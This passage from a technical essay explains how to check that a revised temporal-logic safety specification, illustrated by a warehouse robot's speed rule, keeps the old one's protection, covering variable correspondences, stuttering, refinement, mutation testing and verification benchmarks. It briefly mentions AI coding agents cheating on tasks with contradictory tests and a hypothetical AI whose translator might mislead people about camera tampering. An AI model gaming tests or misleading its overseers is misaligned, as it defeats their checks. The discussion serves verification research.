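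An old specification may also record a choice before the new one makes it. Suppose the old robot model sets a variable called route before departure, while in the new model the robot chooses between left and right at a junction. No record of the past can supply the value of route at departure. For such cases, Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables, which predict a future choice. Lamport and Merz write that they never managed to use the original version on a realistic example, and propose a simpler one that predicts which of several actions will happen next.

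When one specification implements another, Abadi and Lamport prove that adding history and prophecy variables is enough to guarantee a mapping between them under three technical conditions. If the higher-level specification is a pure safety property, an engineer can always write the specifications so that a mapping exists. Hesselink removes two of the conditions and weakens the third by using a variable whose value is chosen once at the start and never changes. Manolios proves that a mapping always exists, without any of these conditions, in a framework that considers the alternative futures of each state. Even when a mapping exists, finding it can be hard in practice.

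### When one step becomes several

The formula G(C) compares the old and new states at the same position in their traces. This doesn't work if the revision changes the length of a step. Suppose the old model advances one second per step and the new one advances a tenth of a second. The old model's next state then corresponds to the new model's state ten steps ahead.

The "next" operator X changes its meaning when the time step shrinks from one second to a tenth of a second. In the old model, G(near → X stopped) required the robot to be stopped one second after a person was near. In the new model, the same formula requires it to be stopped after a tenth of a second. Unlike before, the robot may now stop briefly, start again once the person has left, and be fast when the full second is over. To restore the old requirement, the engineer has to write ten X operators in a row.

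Many specification methods avoid this problem by allowing only properties that are closed under stuttering, which means that repeating a state in a trace, or removing such repetitions, never changes whether the trace satisfies the property. Lamport and Merz give the example of a clock that shows only the hour. If there is also a minute display, the hour stays the same for 59 steps between changes, and the hour clock's specification has to allow that.

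P is closed under stuttering, but G(near → X stopped) is not. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) recalls that every formula without X is closed under stuttering, and that every property of linear temporal logic that is closed under stuttering can be written without X. According to *Events in Property Patterns*, deciding whether a formula is closed under stuttering is PSPACE-complete, so the simplest precaution is to look for X in the old specification.

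Formulas without X still need some care, because a finer model includes moments that the old one skipped. If the old trace consists of every tenth state of the new one, a condition that always holds in the new trace also always holds in the old one, so applying P at every tenth of a second is safe. But a condition that eventually holds in the new trace may never hold in the old one. For example, a robot that touches its charger for 0.3 seconds between two full seconds satisfies "eventually docked" in the new model, but might never have docked in the old one.

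A revision may also add new kinds of events. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (2014) describes a model of a lift, written in the modelling language Event-B, and a refined version that adds events for opening and closing the doors. The property "the doors never close" holds in the original model, which has no door-closing event, but fails in the refined one. The refinement is correct under Event-B's rules, so a correct refinement can still violate a temporal property that held in the original model.

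### Splitting and merging the states of a model

A revision changes the world model as well as the specification, and engineers may hope to reuse an old proof. *A Logic for Correlating Temporal Properties across Program Transformations* (Kanade, Sanyal and Khedker, 2012) gives rules for when this is possible. Kanade and his colleagues developed them to prove that compilers optimise programs correctly, but they apply to any graph of states and transitions. For a split or a merge, the rules require every new state to have an old counterpart and every old state to have a new one.

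| Change to the model | Does "on every path" carry over? | Does "on some path" carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting states | yes | yes |
| Merging states | not in general | yes |
| Removing transitions | yes, for statements about the future | not in general |
| Adding transitions | not in general | yes |

P is a statement about every path, so merging states can invalidate its proof. A merged state has the transitions of all the states it replaces. For example, if the old robot always goes from fast to slow before it stops, a fast robot is never stopped at the next step. Once slow and fast are merged into moving, the robot can go straight from moving to stopped, because a slow robot could.

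Negation also behaves differently after a split than after a merge. Each state after a split has one old counterpart, so a formula about the old state is either true or false there. After revision B, moving corresponds both to a state where the robot is fast and to one where it is not. Kanade and colleagues prove that negation carries over exactly after a split, but only in one direction after a merge. The polarity method therefore needs separate broad and narrow versions.

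The rule for splitting a state assumes that the new states inherit all of the old state's transitions. In a realistic version of revision A, some would be missing, since a person can't get from the front of the robot to the back in a single step. An engineer can treat this as splitting the state and then removing some transitions, and a property that holds "on every path" still holds after both steps. If the revised model also includes a rear sensor that can fail, that adds transitions, and the engineer has to prove the property again.

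Kanade and colleagues also cover revisions that split one step into two by inserting an intermediate state. Most of the rules then require the engineer to show that the relevant formula also holds in the inserted states.

### When one rule becomes several

Some methods assume that each old name corresponds to exactly one new name. Rodrigues, Martins and colleagues (2011), in *Refinement by interpretation in π-institutions*, explain why this is too rigid. Suppose two operations return values of the same type, and a revision gives one operation a more specialised return type. The old type now corresponds to two types in the revised specification, so a one-to-one renaming of types cannot express the change.

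An interpretation can instead translate one sentence into a set of sentences. For example, P could become the two rules G(near_front → ¬fast) and G(near_rear → ¬fast). The new specification, N, then has to imply both, and it fails because it does not imply the second. *The Role of Logical Interpretations in Program Development* (Martins, Madeira and Barbosa, 2014) uses the same approach when a single operation becomes a series of smaller transactions.

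Under an interpretation, everything that followed from the old specification must still follow after translation, and nothing else may follow. Without the second requirement, one could translate every sentence into the empty set, which would preserve all the old consequences because there would be nothing left to prove. The second requirement excludes this translation because even sentences that did not follow from the old specification would appear to follow.

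### Three guards against an empty comparison

The check with G(C) can pass for a trivial reason. Suppose the new model numbers its zones from 0 to 2, and an engineer mistakenly writes near ↔ (zone = 3). Then near is always false, P holds on every matching trace, and any N passes, even "true". This is the background-facts trap again, because the solver assumes the correspondence when it tries to prove P. Hesselink faces a similar problem in one of his methods for relating specifications. A relation that matches no states meets three of the method's four conditions, so the fourth has to exclude it.

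Three extra checks catch the most obvious failures.

1. The correspondence alone must not imply P. The tool removes N and looks for a trace that satisfies G(C) and violates P. With the mistaken zone number there is none. As with other background facts, the engineer should repeat this for each rule in P.
2. N and G(C) must be satisfiable together. An N that contradicts itself passes even under a correct correspondence, and neither of the other guards detects this.
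3. Every new state must have an old counterpart. Suppose an engineer describes revision A in two lines, near ↔ near_front and near ↔ near_rear. Together, these require near_front and near_rear to be equal. The state with a person only behind the robot then has no counterpart and drops out of the comparison, so N passes. The first two guards miss this, because the correspondence still allows a fast robot with people on both sides, and N has traces in which nobody is near.

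The third guard is usually the hardest to check, because it requires that every new state have some old state that satisfies C with it. The other two each need a search for only a single trace. In a small model, a tool can try all the states. If the correspondence defines every old variable by an expression in the new ones, as near ↔ (near_front ∨ near_rear) does, the third guard holds automatically, provided the expressions give only values the old variables could take. Any trace that satisfies N then has a matching old trace, so the second guard can be checked by showing that N alone is satisfiable.

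A correspondence can pass all three guards and still be false. In a warehouse where near covered people both in front of and behind the robot, the formula near ↔ near_front is wrong. It still passes the guards because it does not imply P, is compatible with N, and gives every new state a counterpart. N then passes the comparison even though it leaves a person behind the robot unprotected.

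## Who says how the old and new variables correspond, and can that be tested?

The false correspondence near ↔ near_front passes all three guards, and no further proof would expose it. If somebody swapped the names near_front and near_rear throughout the model, the specification and the correspondence, every proof would still work, because a prover only manipulates names. Somebody has to establish outside the logic which patch of floor each name refers to.

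In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) recommends writing this down as a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising when the term applies. His example pairs `Mother(x, y)` with the rule "x is the genetic mother of y". Without the word "genetic", readers would not know whether to count stepmothers. The rule for `near` might be "some part of a person is within 2 metres of the robot's outline". Jackson concedes that such rules always leave some hard cases, since the physical world isn't formal.

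He distinguishes designations from definitions, which only abbreviate. A warehouse can define its expected stock as all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals. The actual stock has its own recognition rule, which is to count what is on the shelves. "Actual stock equals expected stock" is then a claim about the world that a theft would make false.

The formula near ↔ (near_front ∨ near_rear) can be read as a definition or as a claim about the world. If near is now shorthand for the right-hand side, the formula is true by definition. But near had its own recognition rule in the old specification, so for a strength comparison the formula is a claim. It would be false if the new sensors had a blind spot at the robot's side.

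### Edit records and human authors

The most direct source of a correspondence is a record of the edit. A tool that splits the variable `near` according to a stated rule can save that rule as the correspondence. But the record covers only what the tool changed. If a technician resets the proximity sensor from 2 metres to 1, the model's text stays the same and the change doesn't appear in the record.

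Often a person writes the correspondence afterwards. In medical coding, for example, *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes, for harmonized longitudinal analysis* presents a hand-made table that translates 8,596 of 8,603 Danish diagnosis codes from the eighth edition of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth. Each entry has a quality score, with 59.4% rated excellent and 3.9% given the lowest score. About 40% are also flagged for a specific problem, such as the two editions subdividing diseases differently. Similar scores would help with a safety specification by showing where to use a looser correspondence.

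When a variable has no counterpart, whoever writes the correspondence may fill in a default value. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) uses a hand-written map to transfer plans from a world of coloured blocks to a simulated kitchen. The blocks have no temperature, mass or material, so the map gives every slice of bread a temperature of 0.0, a mass of 0.0 and the material "Unknown". These defaults may be fine for moving bread, but a rule against gripping anything hotter than 60 degrees would never apply. A correspondence that left the temperature open would produce false alarms instead.

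### Inferring the correspondence from behaviour

A program can also look for a correspondence by comparing how the two models behave. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of a model that it then replaces. His program searches for a map from new states to old states and another map back. If the maps are good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts, and the same should hold with the models swapped. The models' predictions of sensor readings should also match.

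In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the ends with the ends, so the goal carries over. The map assigns the middle of the five positions to each of the two old middle positions with probability of about one half.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for de Blanc's agent, but it would if a safety specification forbade one of the two old middle positions. The new middle position would then match both an allowed state and a forbidden one, so a safe translation would have to forbid it, as in revision B. The search also found several local optima, and de Blanc notes that it is impractical for large models.

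A correct map may also not exist, since two models can make identical predictions with different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation is guaranteed to exist, given two models that agree on the probabilities of two observations and whose internal variables each fully explain the statistical dependence between those observations. A variable in one model is then guaranteed to be a function of the other model's variables, whatever those are, exactly when each observation alone determines it. The paper's standard example is temperature, which one can determine from any large chunk of a gas at equilibrium.

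In the robot's case, near could qualify if the camera alone and the laser scanner alone each revealed whether a person was near, and if near accounted for all the dependence between the two. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a person whom only the rear camera can see. It also has an approximate version, in which the other model's variables determine the variable almost completely, but the exceptions may be exactly the rare states that a safety specification is about.

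### Matching actions by their neighbours

*Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (Bernabei and Pugliese, 2026) proposes a lighter method for monitors, which are programs that check a system's traces while it runs. A trace here is a finite sequence of actions, one per step. An update may rename an action or replace it with several others, so the monitor no longer recognises what it should check. The method looks for new actions that occur in the same places as the old ones.

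1. For each occurrence of an action, it records the actions immediately before and after, with a special symbol for the start or end of the trace. The set of all these pairs is the action's neighbours.
2. It finds the actions that occur in only one of the two versions. It treats each unbroken run of them as a single unit and masks the unit with the symbol "!".
3. It checks that the masked units have the same neighbours in both versions, and that each shared action does too.

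Suppose the old system has the traces bac and bad, and the new one has baef and bad. The actions c, e and f are unshared, so after masking both systems have the traces ba! and bad. The neighbouring actions all match, which suggests that the sequence ef has replaced c.

If two systems have the same traces, their actions have the same neighbours, but systems with different traces can also have actions with the same neighbours. Bernabei and Pugliese compare a system with the traces axyb and cxyd to one with the traces axyd and cxyb. As a safety example, let a mean "aisle occupied", c "aisle clear", x "scan", y "plan", b "drive slowly" and d "drive fast". The old robot drives slowly when the aisle is occupied and fast when it is clear. The new robot does the opposite. Yet every action has the same neighbours in both systems, because "scan" and "plan" always come between the state of the aisle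 and the choice of speed.

Recording two actions on each side would reveal this swap. Bernabei and Pugliese allow a window of k actions on each side, and a larger k distinguishes more systems. But a window of size k can't detect the same kind of swap when 2k actions separate the cause from the effect.

They describe the matches as candidates and don't claim that the behaviour is preserved. They have started implementing the method but have not yet measured its accuracy on real traces.

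### Rewriting the formula

Once the actions are matched, a rule rewrites the specification. The table gives each rule for the simplest case.

| Change | Replacement in the formula | Assessment by Bernabei and Pugliese |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming: a becomes b | b for a | preserves the action's role if the match is correct |
| Splitting: a becomes u1 or u2 | u1 ∨ u2 for a | a heuristic whose soundness depends on where a occurs |
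| Sequence: a becomes u1, then u2 | u1 ∧ X u2 for a | not sound for arbitrary formulas |
| Fusing: a1 and a2 both become b | x ∧ X(b ∧ X y) for a1, where x and y are the neighbours of a1 (several pairs are joined by ∨); likewise for a2 | not sound in general; also requires that a1 and a2 had no pair of neighbours in common |

They give no general rule for replacing several actions with several others, and suggest combining the rules or rewriting the formula by hand.

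The polarity of the old action shows when the splitting rule is safe. Their running example is a system that must encrypt every message before sending it. For a run that handles a single message, this is

¬send U Encryptor

or in words, nothing is sent until encryption has happened. (Bernabei and Pugliese put a G in front. With one action per step, that would forbid every send, because Encryptor is false at the step where the message goes out.)

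Suppose an update replaces the action Encryptor with u1, which encrypts the whole message, and u2, which encrypts the text but leaves the recipient's name readable. The splitting rule gives ¬send U (u1 ∨ u2), which allows a run that uses only u2. If Encryptor used to encrypt everything, this formula is weaker than the old requirement. Because Encryptor is in a positive place, a safe translation must use only u1, which is true only when Encryptor would have been.

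Comparing neighbours doesn't distinguish u1 from u2, since both occur between receiving a message and sending it. An action that copied the message without encrypting it would have the same neighbours.

The disjunction is the right choice when the variable is in a negative position. For example, the rule G(Encryptor → X log) requires every encryption to be followed by a log entry. Leaving u2 out of the disjunction would narrow the "if" clause and weaken the rule.

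The sequence rule can also weaken a specification. Suppose the specification is G ¬delete ("never delete"), and deletion now consists of two actions, mark and purge. The rule rewrites the specification as G ¬(mark ∧ X purge), which allows the trace mark, log, purge because purge does not come directly after mark. Forbidding purge by itself would avoid this. With the fusing rule, the replacement is true one step before b happens, so any X in the rest of the formula counts from the wrong step.

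### A correspondence written by a language model

Language models can write correspondences too, and Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, measured how well this works. Their system looks for programming tasks whose description and tests contradict each other, since AI agents often cheat on such tasks. It uses a language model in three roles:

- The first agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification that Lean can execute.
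- The second agent translates the tests into Lean.
- The third agent writes a connector, which turns each test case into an input for the specification and compares the output with what the test demands.

One task's description requires four-digit years, but a corrupted test expects "001" for the year 1. The connector passes 1 to the specification, which returns "0001", and Lean confirms by calculation that the two strings differ.

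The resulting certificate proves that the generated specification fails the translated test, so no program that agrees with the specification can pass that test. It doesn't prove that the specification matches the description, that the translated test matches the original, or that the connector correctly relates the specification to the translated test. The connector plays the same role as the correspondence C does for the robot, and Lean doesn't check either of them against the real world.

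Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and certified 51.1%. It wrongly reported no conflict for 8.1% and was inconclusive for the rest. It also reported a conflict in 6.0% of the original tasks. When the same model judged each task directly, by a majority of five votes, it detected 60.2% of the conflicts and missed the other 39.8%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate with SpecGuard, 72.8%, but certified slightly fewer conflicts than GPT-5.6 Sol.

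Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham audited, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. Seeing the original test next to the corrupted one makes the disputed behaviour easier to locate and connect. When the second agent saw both, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of certified conflicts rose to 67.0%.

A manual audit of 60 certificates found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. One certificate never used the test. The corrupted test required an error message where the description called for none, but the specification could not represent errors, so the connector always returned "test fails". The verdict happened to be right, but Lean would have accepted the proof whatever the test required. This is the same fault as a correspondence that implies P without using N. Running the connector on a test that the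 specification should pass would have exposed it.

The connector may also report that it cannot express a case. This happened in one task where the description concerned only the dimensions of matrices, while the corrupted test concerned an entry in a product of matrices. SpecGuard then returned "inconclusive". A tool that compares safety specifications should also return "inconclusive" when a new state has no old counterpart.

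For safety specifications, an error in the connector could be harder to notice. Each SpecGuard certificate identifies a concrete disagreement that a person can inspect. A claim that N is no weaker than P is a claim that no disagreements exist, so a wrong correspondence may leave nothing to inspect.

### Testing on cases labelled in both vocabularies

An engineer can test a correspondence on cases where the values of both the old and new variables are known. In the warehouse, the old sensor software could run alongside the new software for a few weeks. Each delivery would produce an old trace and a new trace, and a script could check whether C holds at every step.

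*Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database* (Sandhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on hospital records in Alberta. It compared diagnosis codes produced by software that maps clinicians' terms to codes with those in the hospitals' discharge database. Across 498,834 linked records, the average agreement was 43.4%, even for broad three-digit codes. The test doesn't show which set of codes is wrong. Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the mapping, since clinicians' problem lists and discharge records may cover different diagnoses.

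For the robot's rule P = G(near → ¬fast), only one kind of disagreement between the old and new variables is dangerous. If the old near is true while near_front and near_rear are both false, the new rule may let the robot move fast near a person where the old rule forbade it. If near is false while near_front or near_rear is true, the new rule is only stricter. The two kinds are therefore worth counting separately.

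Suppose 3,000 deliveries produce no disagreement. If the true rate of deliveries with a disagreement is p and the deliveries are independent, the probability of seeing none in n deliveries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For n = 3,000, the result is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. An approximation is 3/n.

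This can be combined with the implication proof. If N ∧ G(C) implies P, then P holds in every delivery where N and C both hold. So with 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of deliveries could comply with N and still violate P. For a warehouse with 10,000 deliveries a month, that is up to about ten deliveries.

The cases have to be independent. At ten steps per second, 3,000 steps are only five minutes of driving, and the same person may stand in the same place throughout. The bound also applies only to deliveries like those in the sample. A new controller that reverses more often would put people behind the robot more often, and the old sample wouldn't cover that.

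### Rare dangerous states

Suppose the correspondence is near ↔ near_front, and a person is behind the robot but not in front of it in one delivery out of 10,000. The correspondence is wrong in exactly those deliveries. The probability that 3,000 deliveries include none of them is about 74%, so the faulty correspondence will probably pass. Reducing this probability to 5% would take about 30,000 deliveries.

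Staging the dangerous situation is more efficient, though somebody has to think of it first. If only 20 of the 3,000 deliveries include a person behind the robot, finding no disagreements in those 20 bounds the disagreement rate in that situation at only 13.9%. Finding none in 3,000 independent staged cases with a person behind the robot, in varied positions and lighting, would reduce the bound to 0.1% for situations of that kind.

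The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how a correspondence can hold in normal operation but fail in an emergency. Jackson writes that an indicator meant to show whether a valve was shut instead showed whether the electromagnet that operated it had current. The two agree as long as the valve works. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve stuck open while the control room showed it as closed. The staff also assumed that the reactor core was under water as long as the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, was high enough. The reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so routine records would have supported this assumption. It was false during the accident, and the core partially melted.

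The labels may be wrong in the cases that matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond, and a second program that translates the AI's internal variables into answers to people's questions. The translator might report what those variables imply about the diamond, or it might predict what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Both methods give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but different answers when somebody has tampered with the camera without leaving a visible trace, so labelling more cases that people can judge would not show which method the translator uses. Likewise, if the robot's old and new variables both depend on one camera, they will be counted as agreeing when the camera misses a person.

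### Variables that keep their name

Revision C, in which near changes from "within 2 metres" to "within 1 metre", is the hardest kind of change to detect. A split or a merge introduces new names, so people can see that they need a correspondence, but a redefinition keeps the old name. The method of Bernabei and Pugliese masks only names that the versions don't share, so it treats near as unchanged. The actions around it may not change either. If the robot still slows down after "person near", the order of actions is the same, but the robot slows down a metre closer to the person.

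A redefinition can be accidental. Jackson describes how a term's meaning can drift as it passes between groups in an organisation that each interpret it differently. Keeping a written designation for every variable helps, because the change from 2 metres to 1 then appears in the text.

Testing on past cases is also difficult, because the new sensor setting usually replaces the old one and the logs then contain only one value of near at a time. Even with both values, most cases are uninformative, because the two definitions differ only when the nearest person is between 1 and 2 metres away. An engineer can find those cases by calculating both versions of near for every past delivery, but only if the logs include the measured distance and not just "true" or "false".

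## What can finite tests and mutants show?

A solver may time out before determining whether the new specification N implies the old specification P, and sometimes P exists only as a program that checks recorded traces. An engineer can still test N on particular traces that P forbids, all of which N should reject.

A single trace that P forbids and N accepts is a counterexample, which shows that N has lost some of P's protection. If N rejects a thousand traces that P forbids, it may still accept others. As with recorded deliveries, the rejections only limit how often N is likely to accept forbidden traces of the same kind.

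*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, tried to fix 500 real software issues, and 85.0% of its fixes passed the hidden tests for their issue. An auditing model then searched for further inputs on which a fix failed but the developers' own fix worked. Only 58.2% of the fixes passed the hidden tests and had no such input found.

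### Twelve states

Revision A of the robot's model, which splits near into near_front and near_rear, has 12 states, so an engineer can test every one. P forbids three. The candidate N = G(near_front → ¬fast) allows one of those three, the state in which the robot is fast and the only person nearby is behind it.

Suppose a script picks ten of the 12 states at random, with repetition allowed. It misses the one that matters with probability

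(11/12)¹⁰ ≈ 42%

Picking only from the three states that P forbids is far more efficient, since ten random picks miss the one that N allows with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Trying each of the three once always finds it. If N had rejected all three, the test would have proved that N is no weaker than P, since both are invariants.

Enumeration remains possible for much larger models. If the robot's model stored the distances to the nearest person in front and behind, in whole centimetres up to 10 metres, it would have about three million states, and a computer could try them all. Trace length is a bigger obstacle. With 12 states there are 248,832 traces of five steps and about 62 billion of ten steps. If both specifications relate only one state to the next, checking all 144 pairs of states is enough to show that N is no weaker. For a rule such as "the robot eventually returns to its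 charger", a test that shows a violation has to end in a loop that never reaches the charger.

### Carrying tests across a change of variables

The old tests use the old variables, so the engineer has to translate them before running them on N.

1. Generate traces that violate P. A solver can produce them, or a script can take a recorded trace in which the robot passes a person slowly and change "slow" to "fast".
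2. Use the correspondence to find the new traces that match each of these old traces.
3. Require N to reject all of the new traces.

For P = G(near → ¬fast), a single old state is enough to expose the faulty translation in each of the three revisions:

| Revision | New states that match "near and fast" | Which of them the faulty translation accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A: near split in two | fast with a person in front, behind, or both | fast with a person only behind |
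| B: slow and fast merged | near and moving | near and moving |
| C: near redefined as within 1 metre | fast with near true; fast with near false | fast with near false |

A tool that keeps only one matching trace per old trace can easily miss the fault. In revision A, it might always choose a person in front, and N would then pass every test. Revisions B and C have no exact translation, so a test suite with both forbidden and allowed old traces will place contradictory requirements on N. For safety, the requirement to reject takes priority.

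Tests translated in this way inherit any error in the correspondence. If somebody wrongly wrote near ↔ near_front, step 2 never produces a person who is only behind the robot. Rerunning a physical or simulated scenario avoids this problem. If the old test suite includes a script that places a person 1.5 metres behind the robot and makes the robot drive fast, the engineer can rerun it with the new sensors and record a trace in the new variables without using the correspondence.

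Ma and colleagues do something similar with programs. For each of the 500 issues, they wanted a formal specification that rules out the original bug, but the verifiers could not check the projects' code directly. An AI agent therefore rewrote the buggy and corrected code in a language that the verifier accepts. When a fix repaired several independent faults, each fault had its own buggy version. A specification entered the benchmark only if the corrected version verified against it and every buggy version failed, so all 1,709 buggy versions failed.

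A separate buggy version for each fault would matter for the robot too. A controller that ignores everybody violates N because it drives fast at people in front, so rejecting it doesn't show whether N also protects people behind. Only a controller that slows down for people in front but ignores those behind would expose the fault.

The rewritten programs might differ from the real ones, just as a correspondence might be wrong. Ma and colleagues tested the corrected versions against the projects' real code on 187.9 million inputs, including those for a second set of issues, and found no disagreement. They say this check can refute a rewriting but cannot prove it right.

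### Mutating the program

Somebody has to think of each buggy controller or staged scenario, but mutation tools produce tests automatically by making small changes to a program that meets its specification. One altered program, or mutant, might have a minus sign in place of a plus, and another might lack a condition. The tool then runs a verifier on every mutant against the unchanged specification. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail.

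*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied this idea to 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool makes 40 kinds of change, 30 from mutation tools for other languages and 10 from mistakes that Dafny programmers had corrected in public projects. It made 118,458 mutants. On average, 82% of a program's mutants failed verification against its specification, excluding mutants that were invalid programs or on which the verifier ran out of time. The figure is only about 72% when the mutants of all programs are pooled, because programs with more mutants tended to have lower rates.

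A mutant can pass because the specification is weak or because the mutant behaves exactly like the original program. Amaral and her co-authors examined 284 passing mutants from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. They found that 77 pointed to weak specifications and 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and they could not decide about the other 50. The 77 mutants came from only five specifications. One of these specifications described a method that should return the elements of one list that are missing from another. The specification required every returned element to qualify, but it didn't require the method to return every qualifying element, so an empty list always satisfied it.

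A third reason a mutant may pass a safety property is that the property is meant to leave some choices open. A mutant that makes the robot stop near people instead of slowing down satisfies P, as it should. Even an exact translation of P might therefore have a low mutation score.

The engineer can avoid this problem by checking each mutant against both specifications, using the correspondence to connect P to the new variables. A mutant that N accepts and P rejects, with a trace showing the violation, is a counterexample. The engineer can ignore mutants that both specifications accept, including all those that behave like the original. In revision A, this check finds the fault if the tool happens to delete near_rear from the controller's condition for slowing down. It would find nothing if a separate governor kept the robot at slow or below, because the deletion would then never make the robot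 fast.

Specifications can also have gaps despite a very high score. Ma and colleagues mutation-tested the specifications in their benchmark and those for a second, harder set of issues. Of 25,457 mutants, the specifications rejected 25,163 and accepted 211, with no clear result for the other 83. The specifications had already been selected, since each had to reject at least 80% of its mutants to be admitted. Ma and colleagues reviewed the accepted mutants and note that some are harmless, for example when the change affects a value the specification deliberately leaves free. They consider wrong programs written to exploit a particular weakness a stricter test than random changes.

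The mutation test alters only the functions that a specification describes. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for the 500 issues, and auditing models looked for faults in them. Averaged over three verification languages, only 3.9% of the specifications accepted a buggy version of a function they described, but 42.5% left out part of the behaviour that the issue required. N also leaves out required behaviour. It could reject every mutant of the code that handles people in front of the robot, and so score 100%, without protecting anyone behind the robot.

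### When does a failed check count as a rejection?

A verifier may fail on a mutant for reasons unrelated to the specification. Misu and colleagues give an example from FormalBench, an earlier benchmark that scores a contract by the share of mutants that fail verification. For the Java method that swaps the case of a letter, the faulty contract scored 0.36 and an exact one scored 0.94. An empty contract, which allows every result, still scored 0.09 because OpenJML could not prove a range check inside the mutated code, and FormalBench counted this as a rejection. The exact contract could not reach 1 because two of the 33 mutants behaved like the original.

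In a sample of 55 contracts, only 27% of the rejections FormalBench counted came from a "then" clause that ruled out the mutant's result. In another 32%, the verifier ran out of time, and the rest came from other failures in the mutated code.

Spec-Harness, Misu and colleagues' tool, changes the method's output instead of its code. It takes an input and the correct output, alters the output slightly (for example by adding 1), and uses OpenJML to try to prove that the contract either allows or forbids the pair. If OpenJML can prove neither, the test doesn't count. An empty contract therefore scores 0 for rejecting wrong outputs. Of 14,934 contracts that had passed verification, only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The tool uses five inputs per method, and its ratings of whether contracts were adequate matched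 those of two human raters in 67 of 100 cases.

Spec-Harness also scores the "if" clause separately, by testing whether it covers inputs that the method handles correctly. Houdini, a tool that fills in templates and discards whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest rate of successful verification. But in this test, the "if" clause excluded every valid input in 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts with a "then" clause.

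A similar score could detect the fault in revision A, because the "if" clause of N is false in every test where the only person nearby is behind the robot. But the tests would have to come from P, because nothing in N or the controller indicates that the speed limit was supposed to apply in those situations.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications against 1,640 wrong outputs from mutants of 164 small programs. A language model judges whether a specification accepts a wrong output and, if it thinks so, tries to prove it in Rocq, a proof checker. The specification fails only if the proof succeeds. The model doesn't have to prove that a specification rejects an output, so a specification may pass because the model overlooked something. This is reasonable for comparing language models, but in a safety check a test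 should count as passed only when a tool has proved that N rejects the trace.

### Wrong outputs as a training signal

Wrong outputs can also help train a model that writes specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a Dafny method on various inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model replace each output with a plausible wrong one. A method that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and −1 for an empty list. The tests pair the first list with 14 (its sum), 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99. Suppose a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only one of the four wrong outputs, 3, so it scores 0.25.

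Huang and colleagues note that a perfect score can mean either that the specification is accurate or that the tests miss its weaknesses. They ask a language model to look for wrong outputs that the specification could still accept, and add tests for those.

One of their examples also shows the limits of a strength comparison. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. Huang and colleagues compare three specifications on eight wrong outputs:

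| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| Reference: if the method reports "found", some item matches | 2 of 8 |
| The reference, plus: if the first item matches, the method reports "found" | 5 of 8 |
| The method reports "found" exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 |

The second specification is provably stronger than the reference but still accepts three wrong outputs. Similarly, a proof that N implies P guarantees that the translation lost nothing, but N may still allow anything that P wrongly allows.

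When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for passing verification and rewarded only rejections, the average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before this training began. A test suite for N therefore also needs to check that N allows the necessary scenarios from the strength comparison.

Huang and colleagues count an output as wrong if the program never produces it, a definition that doesn't suit safety properties. If the current controller always slows down near people but never stops, a trace in which it stops would count as wrong, although P allows it. A translation trained to reject such traces would describe the current controller instead of the safety rule. For a translated safety property, the traces counted as wrong must be the ones P forbids.

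The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of mutants. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is none. A mutant of this program never compares the first two numbers. A faulty specification allows the answer −1 for every list, so it accepts the mutant. A test reveals this only if the list's single drop is between the first two numbers, as in 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the mutant wrongly returns −1. For the robot, the corresponding input is a trace in which the only person nearby is behind it.

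### Certificates instead of scores

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) replace the mutation score with evidence that anyone can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every input that its "if" clause covers, and weak if it allows more than one output for at least one such input.

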